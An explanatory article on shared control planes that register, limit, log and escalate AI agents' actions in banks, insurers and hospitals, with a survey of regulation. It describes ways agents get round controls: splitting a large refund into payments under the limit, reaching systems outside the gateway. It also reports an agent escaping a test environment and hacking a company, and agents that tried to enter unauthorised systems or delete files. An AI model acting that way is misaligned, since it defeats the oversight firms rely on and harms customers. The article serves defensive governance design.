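# Shared control planes, audit trails and human intervention for AI agents in regulated industries

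## What a shared control plane for AI agents is

A shared control plane for AI agents is a software layer that registers all of an organisation's agents, controls which actions they may take, records what they did and brings in a person when an action requires one. Banks, insurers and hospitals now run agents that move money, change records and write to customers. These agents come from different departments and suppliers, but the firm is responsible for all of them. The term "control plane" comes from computer networking, where engineers have long separated the part of a system that makes decisions from the part that carries them out.

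### Agents and tool calls

An *AI agent* is software built on a language model that plans a series of steps and carries them out through other systems. There is no agreed definition stricter than this. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and lists common features instead: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Draft guidance published in June 2026 by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that sets standards for financial regulation, had a narrower scope. According to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), it covered autonomous systems that plan, reason and carry out complex goals independently. Much of what companies run is less autonomous than that. IMDA notes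 that most agents in business use are hybrids, in which fixed rules determine some steps and the model chooses the others.

An agent uses other systems through *tool calls*, which are requests to read, change or send something, such as looking up an account, amending an address or issuing a payment. The language model produces only text, so a tool call is text in an agreed format that the software around the model picks up and passes on. A control can be placed between the request and its execution.

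For the purposes of control, an agent differs from a chatbot because it takes actions, and from fixed automation because a model selects those actions at the time. A chatbot answers a question about refunds, and a person decides what to do with the answer. Fixed automation follows steps that a programmer wrote beforehand. When a cancellation code arrives, for example, the script pays the refund, and a tester can check every branch before release. An agent may read a complaint, search the transaction history, compare two entries and request a payment, though no programmer wrote down that sequence. ITPro's *Most enterprises are still unprepared to operationalize it* reports that analysts at the research firm Forrester blame part of companies' trouble with agents on the habit of treating them like chatbots, when agents need the shared data, registries and routing of a distributed system.

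Testers cannot list an agent's paths in advance, so much of the checking has to happen when the agent acts. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call this a move from access control to action control. Access control determines whether a user may open a refund system, while action control determines whether a specific refund amount may go to a specific account at that moment.

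### From routers to agents

A router passes packets of data between networks, and it has two parts. The control plane chooses routes. It exchanges information with other routers, compares this with any routes an administrator has entered by hand, and writes the result into a table. The data plane looks up the destination of each packet that arrives and sends the packet on. This split lets engineers build the data plane for speed and regularity, and keep policy and exceptions in the control plane.

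In a conventional network, every router has its own control plane. Software-defined networking, which companies began to deploy around 2010, moves this function into a controller, a program with information about the whole network. An administrator writes a rule once, and the controller installs it in every switch. The controller can do this in advance or wait until a switch receives a packet that matches no rule and sends a request for instructions. Earlier attempts to separate the control plane had stalled. Many engineers thought the separation was risky because a control plane failure could take down the network, and equipment makers feared that a standard interface between the control plane and the forwarding hardware would let competitors into the market. Both concerns also apply to shared control planes for AI agents.

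IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* applies networking terms directly to agents. Each agent runs its tasks in the data plane, and the control plane above it holds the rules. The analogy misleads in one respect, because the data plane is the unpredictable half of an agent system, whereas in a network it is the simple and predictable half. Firms separate control from the agents mainly because they cannot rely on agents to limit their own behavior.

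In the December 2025 Forrester post *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market*, the analyst Leslie Joseph divided agent technology into three planes. The build plane holds what developers need to make agents, such as access to models, connections to tools and test suites. The orchestration plane fits agents and ordinary software into a business process and moves each task along it. The control plane supervises all the agents, regardless of who made them or where they run. Joseph argued that it must stand outside the other two so that a firm can still monitor and intervene when an agent, or the platform under it, misbehaves.

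He cited Airbnb and JPMorgan as precedents. Airbnb runs its product experiments under independent guardrails that halt an experiment when its measurements drift too far, and JPMorgan has a risk function that validates models separately from the teams that build them. The first is a precedent for separate software and the second for separate people. A firm could easily buy the software and still leave the same team in charge of both the agent and its limits.

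Sources still differ on which functions belong to a control plane. IBM includes request routing and the management of agents' memory. Forrester assigns orchestration to a separate plane, but also writes that the control plane "orchestrates" agents. The architecture from Darapaneni and colleagues stays closer to the core functions an examiner will ask about, which are deciding, enforcing and recording.

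### What sharing adds

A shared control plane gives a firm one registry, one set of rules and one record across departments and vendors, rather than a separate control plane for each agent. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for such a layer, points out that without it, every application has to handle access, policy, tool authorisation and audit evidence for itself. A bank that buys its card-services agent from one supplier and its mortgage agent from another, and builds a third in-house, would then have three refund limits and three log formats. If a customer complained about something that two of the agents did between them, someone would have to work out what happened by combining their logs by hand.

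The same fragmentation can occur inside a single action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules something and notifies people. This may trigger four unconnected decisions, at the network firewall, the identity provider, the device check and the gate that protects classified data, each with its own audit record. The paper proposes making the decision in one place. The four existing systems would carry it out, and each would record in a shared log whether it had done so.

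Shared control planes are still hard to buy off the shelf. Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) draws on Joseph's February 2026 poll of 47 technology vendors. Joseph found no mature standard that lets an agent's identity and permissions travel with it from one vendor's platform to another's. If a bank withdraws an agent's access to a tool, no common format carries that change into every system where the agent works, so engineers write each connection by hand. Seventy-nine percent of the vendors called agent control planes a distinct product category, though they have a commercial interest in saying so. Stronger evidence is that 40 percent reported customers explicitly asking for one. A few months later, Forrester's survey of the market listed 33 vendors, according to Airia (2026), which is one of them.

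Sharing a control plane also concentrates risk, as the network engineers feared. A badly written rule affects every department at once, and an outage in the shared layer can halt every agent in the firm.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a bank's customer writes that the bank has charged her the same $300 fee twice. An agent reads the message, searches her account, finds two entries and issues a tool call to the payment system to refund her $300. The bank lets this agent pay refunds of up to $200 on its own, requires a person's approval for refunds between $200 and $500, and forbids anything larger.

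The *registry* is the list of all agents, with their owners, purposes, tools and permissions. The control plane looks up the agent and finds that its owner is the head of card services, its purpose is to handle fee complaints, and it may use the refund tool. The control plane blocks any agent that is not on the list.

The *identity check* confirms that the call comes from the registered agent and establishes whose authority the agent is acting on. The agent presents a credential that can be traced back through the *delegation chain*, the sequence of people and agents through which it received its authority. Here, a service manager authorised an agent that sorts complaints, and that agent passed this complaint to the refund agent.

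The *policy engine* compares the proposed action with the written rules and returns a decision. The bank's $200 threshold is an *autonomy limit*, a rule that sets which actions an agent may take without a person's approval. Because the $300 payment is over the limit, the engine allows it only if a person approves.

The *enforcement point* is the place in the tool call's path where that decision takes effect. It holds the call from when the agent issues it until the decision is made. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway that acts as one, intercepting each call that passes through it and evaluating the call outside the agent's code. A customer who talks the model into a bad refund therefore hasn't changed the check.

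At the *approval point*, the action waits until a named person accepts or rejects it. A supervisor sees the amount, the account and the two fee entries, and accepts the action. The enforcement point then releases the call and the bank pays.

The *audit trail* is the protected record from which an outsider can reconstruct what happened, under which rule and on whose authority. For this refund, it holds the agent's identity, the call, the rule, the engine's decision, the supervisor's name and the result of the payment. Much of this takes little extra work to collect. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) observes that the engine already has the details of each step when it decides, so it only has to save them.

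A *stop control* halts one agent, a group of agents or all of them. An ordinary refund doesn't involve it. If the bank learns at noon that the agent has misread fee entries all morning, an operator suspends the agent, and its next call fails at the enforcement point. Suspending the agent doesn't recover the money it has already paid out.

Real rules of this kind are short. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example for a refund tool, written in Cedar, a language Amazon developed for writing permissions. The rule permits the call if the user's name is John and the amount is below 500, so our $300 refund would pass with no approval point. AWS states the requirement as "$500 or less", but the rule tests for less than 500, so the engine would refuse John a refund of exactly $500. The rule also checks the user but not the agent. On its face, any agent that reached the gateway with John's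 login would satisfy it, which is one reason to give agents their own identities.

Not every rule has to be checked at every step. In the design that *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes, the engine checks all the rules that depend only on the agent once, at registration, and checks the rules that depend on what the agent is doing when it acts. A network controller does much the same when it installs some rules before traffic arrives and supplies others on request.

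### Approval, live monitoring and sampling review

The supervisor in the example stepped in before the payment, but people can also watch agents as they work or check their actions afterwards. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as any payment. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, it needs no approval, though somebody may audit its actions later. One agent can work at several levels. For example, the bank's refund agent issues a $150 refund without approval but waits for a supervisor to approve a $300 one.

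Approval is the only one of these methods that catches a mistake before the money leaves the bank. It takes a person's time for each action and makes the customer wait, and IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. This is why there is interest in choosing when to require approval. The FSB told firms in its final guidance of October 2026 to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, as reported in The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

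In live monitoring, a person, or a program that alerts a person, follows the agents' actions as they happen and can intervene. It suits faults that show up as a pattern. A single $150 refund does not look odd, but sixty in an hour do. An operator who notices the pattern can suspend the agent to prevent further refunds, but those sixty have already been paid.

*Sampling review* means checking a chosen share of actions after the agent has carried them out. It takes little staff time but is weak at finding individual errors. Suppose the agent pays 2,000 small refunds a week without approval, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer checks one in fifty, picked at random. Each wrong refund has a 2 percent chance of being checked, so the chance that the reviewer sees none of the 20 in a given week is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67 percent. Over a year, however, the sample gives a fair estimate of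 the error rate, which the bank needs to decide whether $200 is the right limit.

### Why regulated firms want the layer, and where it stops

A regulated firm remains responsible for what its AI agents do, under duties that vary by sector and country, and it must be able to produce evidence. If an examiner asks who allowed a payment and under which rule, the firm can look up the answer in a single audit trail, whereas with separate logs from a dozen vendors it would have to investigate and might find that one vendor never recorded the rule.

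The control plane does all this only for calls that pass through it. The guarantee AWS describes covers actions that go through the gateway, so it doesn't cover an agent that reaches the payment system by another route. Such routes are more likely with agents that operate a computer and browser directly because, as IMDA notes, these agents do not depend on specifically defined tools. Agents that a department has set up without telling anyone also operate outside the control plane. Technical boundaries can also fail. The Express Tribune reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

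Rules also catch only what the people who wrote them thought of. Suppose the refund agent decides that a customer is owed $900. The bank forbids a payment of that size, but five refunds of $180 would each fall under the autonomy limit, and an engine that checks one call at a time would allow all five. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* proposes a partial solution in which the engine keeps a few running values for each task, such as the number of steps so far and whether anyone has given approval, and checks each new action against them. A running total of refunds could be one of these values, and it would stop the fifth payment or one as early as the second, depending on the bank's limit for the total. But the values are kept separately for each task, so an agent that spread the refunds over five tasks would start from zero each time, unless the rules also covered that case.

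A shared control plane doesn't ensure that an agent's decision is right. Suppose the two entries behind the $300 refund were fees for two different services, both properly due. The refund is a mistake even though the agent is in the registry, its credential is valid, the amount is within the rules, a supervisor has approved it after glancing at two identical figures, and the record is complete. A router can forward a packet correctly using the address on it, but nothing in a tool call for $300 shows whether the bank owes the money. The FSB moved towards this view in its final text, which, according to The Express Tribune, dropped a draft recommendation that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees" and instead told them to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A control plane can limit the loss from such a misreading to $300 and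 preserve the evidence, but making misreadings rarer takes a better model, better account data or a supervisor with time to open both entries.

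## What regulators require of limits, records and human oversight

Few binding rules mention AI agents by name. A bank or hospital that deploys one is mostly subject to older rules that cover activities such as keeping order records or denying an insurance claim, whatever technology is used. Guidance that does name agents has come largely from financial authorities. Anyone designing a control plane has to distinguish binding rules from guidance. A regulator can fine a firm for breaking a binding rule. Guidance sets out how a regulator or standard-setter thinks firms should act, and a firm that departs from it may have to explain why. A proposal has no legal force, though it may show what the next rule will contain.

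### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

The Financial Stability Board published its final guidance on AI for financial firms on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the guidance's twelve voluntary practices, four on governing AI across the firm and eight on managing each use of it. In its June consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the FSB called the practices a "menu" and warned that adopting them does not excuse a firm from its duties under domestic law.

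According to The Express Tribune, the FSB made its recommendations on agents stricter after feedback on the draft, and the final version calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses as well as risk-based triggers for approval.

The FSB draft had already suggested requiring approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's original scope. Asking for clear triggers makes this harder to satisfy with a general policy. A policy engine can't evaluate "high-risk", so someone in the firm has to translate it into conditions the engine can check, such as whether a payment exceeds $200, whether the payee is new, or whether the agent has called a tool missing from its registry entry. They should also record their reasons, because a trigger based on risk needs a risk assessment behind it.

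The draft was most specific about agents that handle money. It suggested having one or two people approve transactions above a certain value, keeping an audit trail of agents' transactions, and keeping agents out of payment systems altogether so that a person executes each payment. The last measure is far more restrictive than an approval threshold. Under it, the refund agent described earlier, which pays up to $200 on its own, could only prepare refunds.

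#### Why the draft did not ask people to watch everything

The FSB draft called real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions impractical as the use of agents grows. An agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make a mistake in any of them. Suppose a bank's agents pay 2,000 refunds a week and take 100 steps for each. Checking every step for ten seconds would take about 556 hours a week, so the bank would need fourteen full-time employees to do it.

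The draft proposed varying the form of oversight with the risk. A person might approve every decision where accuracy is more important than speed, such as whether to approve a health insurance claim. A chatbot could handle routine enquiries alone and alert staff when a customer seemed frustrated. For the most autonomous systems, people would set the boundaries and decide how much freedom to allow. The draft also listed a "kill switch", which could shut a system down or return its work to people in stages, and a way for customers to contest a decision.

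In its draft, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) expected AI to do some of the monitoring, with people responding to the alerts. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that a May 2026 toolkit from IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, also describes authorities experimenting with AI that assesses other AI. The FSB insisted in its draft that the firm and individuals in it remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. Every automated alert in a control plane therefore needs a named recipient with the power to act on it.

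One of the draft's case studies shows how human approval can scale. A large international bank uses an agent to look for new fraud patterns and propose detection rules. The bank processes millions of payments a day, too many for a team to review one by one, so its fraud analysts instead approve each new rule before the bank starts using it. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20 percent in the first half of its 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier. The draft attributes only part of that fall to the agent. However, if an analyst approves a bad rule, it affects every payment the rule covers.

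#### What the draft wanted in the record

The FSB draft recommended giving each agent its own identifier and documenting its key intermediate steps. The record might include the agent's reasoning at each decision, the data and tools it used, the final outcome and how the agent itself interpreted success. That last item is unusual, and it is useful because it can explain an agent's behavior to a reviewer. For example, the refund agent may refund doubtful claims because it counts a closed complaint as success.

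Under the draft, firms were also to look for patterns in agents' use of tools, such as querying more customer records than a task requires, and to investigate reviewers who consistently approve whatever an agent recommends. A firm can investigate reviewers this way only if the control plane stores each reviewer's decisions along with the agent's actions.

The final guidance includes a case that supports limits on tools. DIGIT reports that a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access unauthorised systems, and that one agent tried to delete data files. Attempts made during a test are weak evidence of how often such things happen in live use, but they show why a firm shouldn't rely on instructions to keep an agent out of a system that its credentials would let it enter.

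#### Why "synthetic employees" was poor advice

The draft advised adapting human-resources controls to agents as their numbers grew, but the final text dropped this advice. The approach has some appeal because an employee has a manager, a job description and a set of permissions, and the registry gives an agent much the same. But a firm that grants a new clerk broad access also relies on the clerk to understand what the access is for, and relying on an agent in this way is unsafe because it may misread its goals.

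The FSB draft's chapter on security was already in some tension with its employee analogy. The chapter recommended giving agents and their sub-agents the fewest permissions their tasks require, and adjusting those permissions in real time, because access systems designed for human users have limitations when applied to agents. A control plane that followed this advice would give an agent permission to refund one customer's fee and withdraw it when the case closed, whereas one based on the employee analogy might give the agent a clerk's standing access to every account.

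#### What the industry and its critics said

The consultation ran from 10 June to 22 July 2026, and the FSB (2026) published responses from banks' and insurers' associations, AI companies and individuals. Large firms were generally comfortable with the approach. JPMorganChase said it was "strongly aligned" with it, and GFMA (2026), a trade association for global financial firms, welcomed the report.

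Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, objected that firms with a commercial interest in moving fast would themselves choose which practices to adopt. The document could then end up approving whatever each firm was already doing. That criticism is hard to answer from the text of a voluntary framework. The best reply is that supervisors may use the framework anyway. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's reading of the draft, expects the practices to influence supervision and advises firms to maintain a central inventory of their AI. A shared registry would supply the part of that inventory that covers agents.

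Stephen T, an individual, made a more technical proposal to turn the draft's aspirations into controls that an examiner can test. He asked the FSB to recommend a time limit for fully deactivating a high-risk agent after the decision to do so, and to have firms measure and test whether they meet it. A firm can adopt such a limit without waiting for a regulator, and it is a better test of a stop control than asking whether one exists.

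### United States finance: old duties and a gap for banks

FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, discussed agents by name in its 2026 annual oversight report, published in December 2025. Its concerns included agents that act without a person's approval, agents that exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and chains of reasoning that make an outcome hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider how to monitor agents' access to systems, where to involve a person, and how to track and restrict agents' actions and decisions. The report is guidance and creates no new duties. FINRA's binding rule on supervision, Rule 3110, requires a firm to supervise its business and the people who conduct it, and FINRA says its rules apply whatever technology the firm uses.

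Binding law is most exact about record-keeping. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) specifies which business records broker-dealers must preserve and in what form. A firm may store electronic records so that nobody can rewrite or erase them. Since amendments in 2022, it may instead use a system that keeps a complete, time-stamped history of each record, including every change and deletion and, where applicable, the identity of the individual responsible.

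The SEC calls this history an audit trail, but it is narrower than the audit trail a control plane needs. It shows what happened to a record, but would not show which policy allowed an agent to place an order or who approved it. The word "individual" is also a poor fit for agents. If an agent amends an order record, a sensible firm would store the agent's identifier and its delegation chain so that an examiner can trace the change to a person.

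Rule 17a-4 doesn't mention agents, and it doesn't require firms to keep every line of an agent's log. A message that an agent sends a customer about an order is a business communication, so the firm must keep it. The firm probably doesn't have to keep the discarded drafts and internal steps behind the message, unless they fall into one of the rule's other categories. Firms may still want to keep them for the reasons in the FSB's draft, though the draft is guidance and, unlike the SEC's rule, doesn't have the force of law.

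The most relevant American guidance for banks used to be SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 document on model risk, which is the risk of loss from wrong or misused models. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other federal banking agencies replaced it with revised guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are novel and changing quickly.

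Despite the exclusion, a bank's duties on safe and sound operation, consumer protection and money laundering still apply to whatever its agents do. But the exclusion means that the revised guidance gives a bank no tailored standard for validating an agent or for deciding how independent the validators should be. Many banks will presumably keep using the model-risk process, in which people outside the development team test a model and challenge its assumptions. That process suits the model inside an agent better than the agent itself, whose risk also depends on its tools and permissions.

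American supervisors also show little sign of wanting strict rules for minor uses. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in July 2026 that low-risk AI should be regulated more lightly. She also chairs the FSB committee to which the GFMA addressed its comments. Her position is compatible with the FSB's triggers, since a risk-based threshold also identifies the actions that need little attention.

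### The UK: existing duties, applied to agents

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is applying its existing rules to AI and does not intend to introduce AI-specific ones, according to Ropes & Gray (2026), who also report that firms should be able to produce evidence of how their AI governance works in practice. The main binding rules are the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the senior managers regime, which makes named executives answerable for their areas of the business. The FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, confirmed in Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) that both would apply to agents, and identified the speed at which agents act as the main new risk.

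The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, is guidance on how existing law applies and what the regulator expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

The FCA's main concern is with agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, writes that firms must identify which of these activities require authorisation, the FCA's permission to carry on regulated business. Some products may need it at launch, and others may become regulated as they develop. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, reports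 that technology companies can't avoid the question of authorisation by describing themselves as mere providers.

This affects how a firm manages its registry. Suppose a company offers an agent that compares savings accounts, and an engineer gives it a tool for transferring money between them. The change adds one line to a list of permissions in the control plane, but the company may have begun an activity for which it legally needs authorisation. The registry would catch the problem if it sent such changes to a compliance officer before they took effect, instead of letting the agent's owner add tools freely.

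The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the senior managers regime prescribes no senior manager responsibility for AI, so firms must decide for themselves who is accountable. The head of card services might own the refund agent while the chief technology officer owns the control plane that approved the refund. Unless the firm has decided in advance which of them is accountable for a bad rule, each can blame the other. Addleshaw Goddard also notes that SS1/23, the UK's supervisory statement on model risk for banks, predates the widespread use of generative AI and doesn't explicitly address all of its risks.

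The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), updated on 1 December, adds examples of good and poor practice to the regulator's general expectations. The examples come from its supervision and its testing programmes with firms. O'Hanlon's coverage of this work, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026), reports the regulator's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. The examples don't bind firms, but a firm whose practice resembles one of the poor ones would struggle to defend it under the Consumer Duty.

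### Healthcare: records, devices and denials

American health law has no equivalent of the FSB's chapter on agents, but three bodies of rules apply to agents indirectly. Each affects a different part of the control plane.

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, applies to hospitals, health insurers and the vendors that handle patient data for them. Its audit controls standard requires mechanisms that both record and examine activity in any system containing or using electronic health information, and another provision requires regular review of the logs. The rule also requires a unique identifier for each user, which it defines as a "person or entity" with authorised access. It doesn't mention AI agents, but a hospital that lets five agents share one login will struggle to show which of them opened a patient's file.

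HIPAA applies to the control plane as well as the agents. If an agent's tool calls contain diagnoses or names, the layer that intercepts and stores those calls also holds health information. The hospital then has to control and log access to that layer, and an outside company that operates it for the hospital generally has duties under HIPAA too.

The second body of rules decides when software is a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted certain software that supports clinical decisions, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. To qualify, software must do all of the following:

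- work from medical information without analysing medical images or signals;
- support or give recommendations to a health professional;
- let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The January revision loosened the FDA's approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, but it did not extend the exemption to software that acts without a professional. An agent that suggests a lower dose and shows the laboratory results behind the suggestion may qualify. By editing one rule in the policy engine, the hospital could raise the autonomy limit and let the agent change the dose itself. The agent would then no longer merely support a professional's decision, and the FDA may treat it as a device. Agents that do purely administrative work, such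 as scheduling, fall under a separate exemption.

State insurance laws come closest to specifying when a person must approve a decision. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to make any decision to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers may use AI in their reviews but not to make those decisions. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent judgment. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, also require a health professional with suitable expertise to review denials based on medical necessity.

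These laws treat approvals and refusals differently. In California an agent may approve a scan, but a clinician must make any decision to refuse one. The policy engine therefore has to check the outcome of a decision as well as its type and cost. Partial approvals also need a clinician, since granting six physiotherapy sessions when a doctor has asked for twelve modifies the request. A rule that checked only for the word "deny" would let the agent issue a partial approval without a clinician.

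Texas's SB 815 goes further and bars firms that review medical necessity from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". It isn't clear whether an agent may draft a denial for a doctor to sign. A cautious insurer would limit its Texas agent to gathering evidence, so one control plane needs different rules for different states. State insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, so the agent's permissions may also depend on who funds the patient's plan.

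### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the only law discussed here that sets rules specifically for AI on both logs and human oversight. It does not name agents, but its definition of an AI system covers software with varying degrees of autonomy, which is broad enough to include them. However, the duties most relevant to a control plane apply only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace how it worked and spot risks. The article leaves open most of what the logs must contain, and lists minimum fields only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data. Under Article 19, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer,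 the organisation that uses the system, for the logs under its control. Financial institutions may keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust them too much, disregard or reverse their output, and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 adds that the deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. A reviewer who is formally allowed to reject an agent's decisions, but whose manager expects forty approvals an hour, arguably lacks the authority and support.

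A bank that buys a credit agent is a deployer. If it builds the agent itself, it is generally both provider and deployer and owes both sets of duties.

In finance, the high-risk list includes AI used to assess individuals' creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for their life and health insurance. It explicitly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. In health, it includes AI used to triage emergency patients or to help public authorities decide who is eligible for healthcare services. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is also high-risk if an outside body must assess the device. The refund agent fits none of these categories, so the Act would not require logs for it, although banking and consumer law may.

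Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit and insurance, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. As of December 2026, the four articles are therefore law but do not yet apply. A firm choosing a control plane now will probably still be using it in 2028, so there is a good case for testing it against Articles 12 and 14 before signing a contract.

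### How long to keep the records

Retention periods vary widely by type of record. The SEC's Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers to keep core records such as ledgers for six years and many others, including business communications, for three. Both kinds must be easily accessible for the first two years. American banks must keep suspicious activity reports and their supporting documents for five years after filing. HIPAA requires the documentation under its Security Rule to be kept for six years. It sets no separate period for raw system logs, and a cautious hospital keeps those for six years too. The EU AI Act's six-month period is a minimum, and other laws may require longer.

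A single retention setting for the whole control plane would therefore be either illegal for some records or wasteful for others. The control plane has to label each record by type when creating it, and a deletion job has to check the label. If a supplier stores an agent's logs and deletes them after 90 days, the firm is in breach even though its own systems work correctly. The FSB draft recommended contracts that secure access, audit and information rights from AI suppliers, and a retention period belongs in the same clause.

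### Duties and design requirements

The table sets out the position in December 2026.

| Duty | Who is bound | Legal force | What the control plane must therefore do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set risk-based triggers for approval and oversee higher-risk uses more closely | No one; addressed to financial firms worldwide | Guidance that names agents (FSB, final text) | Hold any call that meets a written trigger until a named person decides |
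| Identify each agent, record its key steps and check for automatic approvals | No one; addressed to financial firms worldwide | Consultation text that names agents (FSB, June draft) | Give each agent its own identifier; store tool use, outcomes and reviewers' decisions |
| Track and restrict agents' actions | US brokerage firms, through FINRA's general supervision rule | Guidance that names agents; the supervision rule is binding and does not | Log actions and limit access to systems by agent |
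| Preserve business records in a protected form | US broker-dealers | Binding law; agents not named (SEC Rule 17a-4) | Prevent erasure or keep a full history of changes, traceable from agent to person |
| Manage model risk | No one; addressed to US banks | Guidance that excludes agents | Nothing specific; the bank must set its own standard for validation |
| Deliver good outcomes for customers and hold senior managers to account | UK authorised firms | Binding rules; the FCA statement applying them to agents is guidance | Record the accountable manager; send new tools to compliance before activation |
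| Record and examine activity involving health data | US hospitals, health insurers and their vendors | Binding law; agents not named (HIPAA) | Log access under separate agent identities, review the logs and protect the control plane's own data |
| Meet device rules unless an exemption applies | Makers of medical software in the US | Binding law, with FDA guidance; agents not named | Require regulatory review before an agent moves from recommending to acting |
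| Have a clinician decide medical-necessity denials | Insurers and reviewers under state law, such as California's | Binding law; names AI or automated systems, not agents | Hold every denial, delay or reduction for a qualified clinician; vary rules by state |
| Record events automatically and keep logs for at least six months | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI in the EU | Binding law from December 2027 or August 2028; agents not named | Generate logs automatically and block early deletion |
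| Enable competent people to override and stop the system | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI in the EU | Binding law from the same dates; agents not named | Provide override and stop controls and assign them to trained staff |
| Deactivate high-risk agents within a tested time limit | No one | Proposal (Stephen T) | Measure the time from the stop decision to full deactivation |

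## Registering every agent and choosing who runs the control plane

Most of the duties in the previous section depend on a firm knowing which agents it has. A bank can't limit an agent or keep its records for six years if nobody outside one department has heard of it. So the firm has to build a registry before it can enforce much, and decide whose software will hold the registry and apply the limits on agents.

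### Finding the agents a firm already has

Many agents enter a firm without a purchase or a formal project. They often reach other systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. A program that offers tools in this format is called an MCP server, or tool server, and an employee can install one without asking anyone. *Three Key Operational Patterns You Need to Prevent MCP Horror Stories* (2026), published by the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that looks after MCP, gives the example of an engineer in a hurry who finds a tool server through a web search and installs it without review. In another talk summarised by the foundation, Shannon Williams of the software company Obot AI mentioned a firm that learned of a tool server on its systems because of a breach.

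Issued credentials are the best place to start looking for agents, because an agent needs a key, token or password to change a record in a protected system. The firm's identity provider, which handles sign-in, lists program accounts and the outside applications that staff have allowed to act for them. Cloud platforms and business systems keep their own lists. This search misses agents that work under an employee's login, which is common according to *Back to the Future*, a post by identity specialists at NIST, the US standards agency.

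The administration pages of AI assistants show which connectors staff have switched on, and configuration files on laptops name the tool servers that coding agents use. Network traffic shows which machines call a model provider, so it can reveal a forgotten script that runs every night, but not a tool server that accepts connections only from programs on the same laptop. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, writes that firms typically find several times more tool servers than their IT departments expected. Purchasing records can reveal agents that run entirely on a supplier's computers, such as one bundled with software the firm already rents.

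Comparing two searches gives a rough estimate of how many agents both missed. Suppose the credential search finds 60 agents, the network search finds 50, and 40 appear in both. The network search has found two thirds of the agents on the credential list. If it has also found two thirds of all agents, the true total is about 75, and the two searches together have found 70 of them. That estimate is probably low, since both searches are likely to miss an agent running on a laptop with a borrowed login.

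Any agent registry starts going out of date immediately. The consulting firm BCG recommends giving developers a template that registers each new agent automatically. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* requires a person to decide whether an agent enters the registry. The two approaches are compatible if the template fills in the technical fields and the agent has no access to live systems until somebody approves the rest of the entry.

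### What a registry entry holds

Here is how the entry for the refund agent might look.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | card-refunds-01 |
| Owner | Helen Brandt, head of card services |
| Purpose | Resolve customers' complaints about card fees |
| Model and version | Supplier's model, release 4.1; bank's instructions, version 12 |
| Tools | Read complaints; search card transactions; request a refund; reply to the customer |
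| Data | Contact details and twelve months of card transactions, for the complaining customer only |
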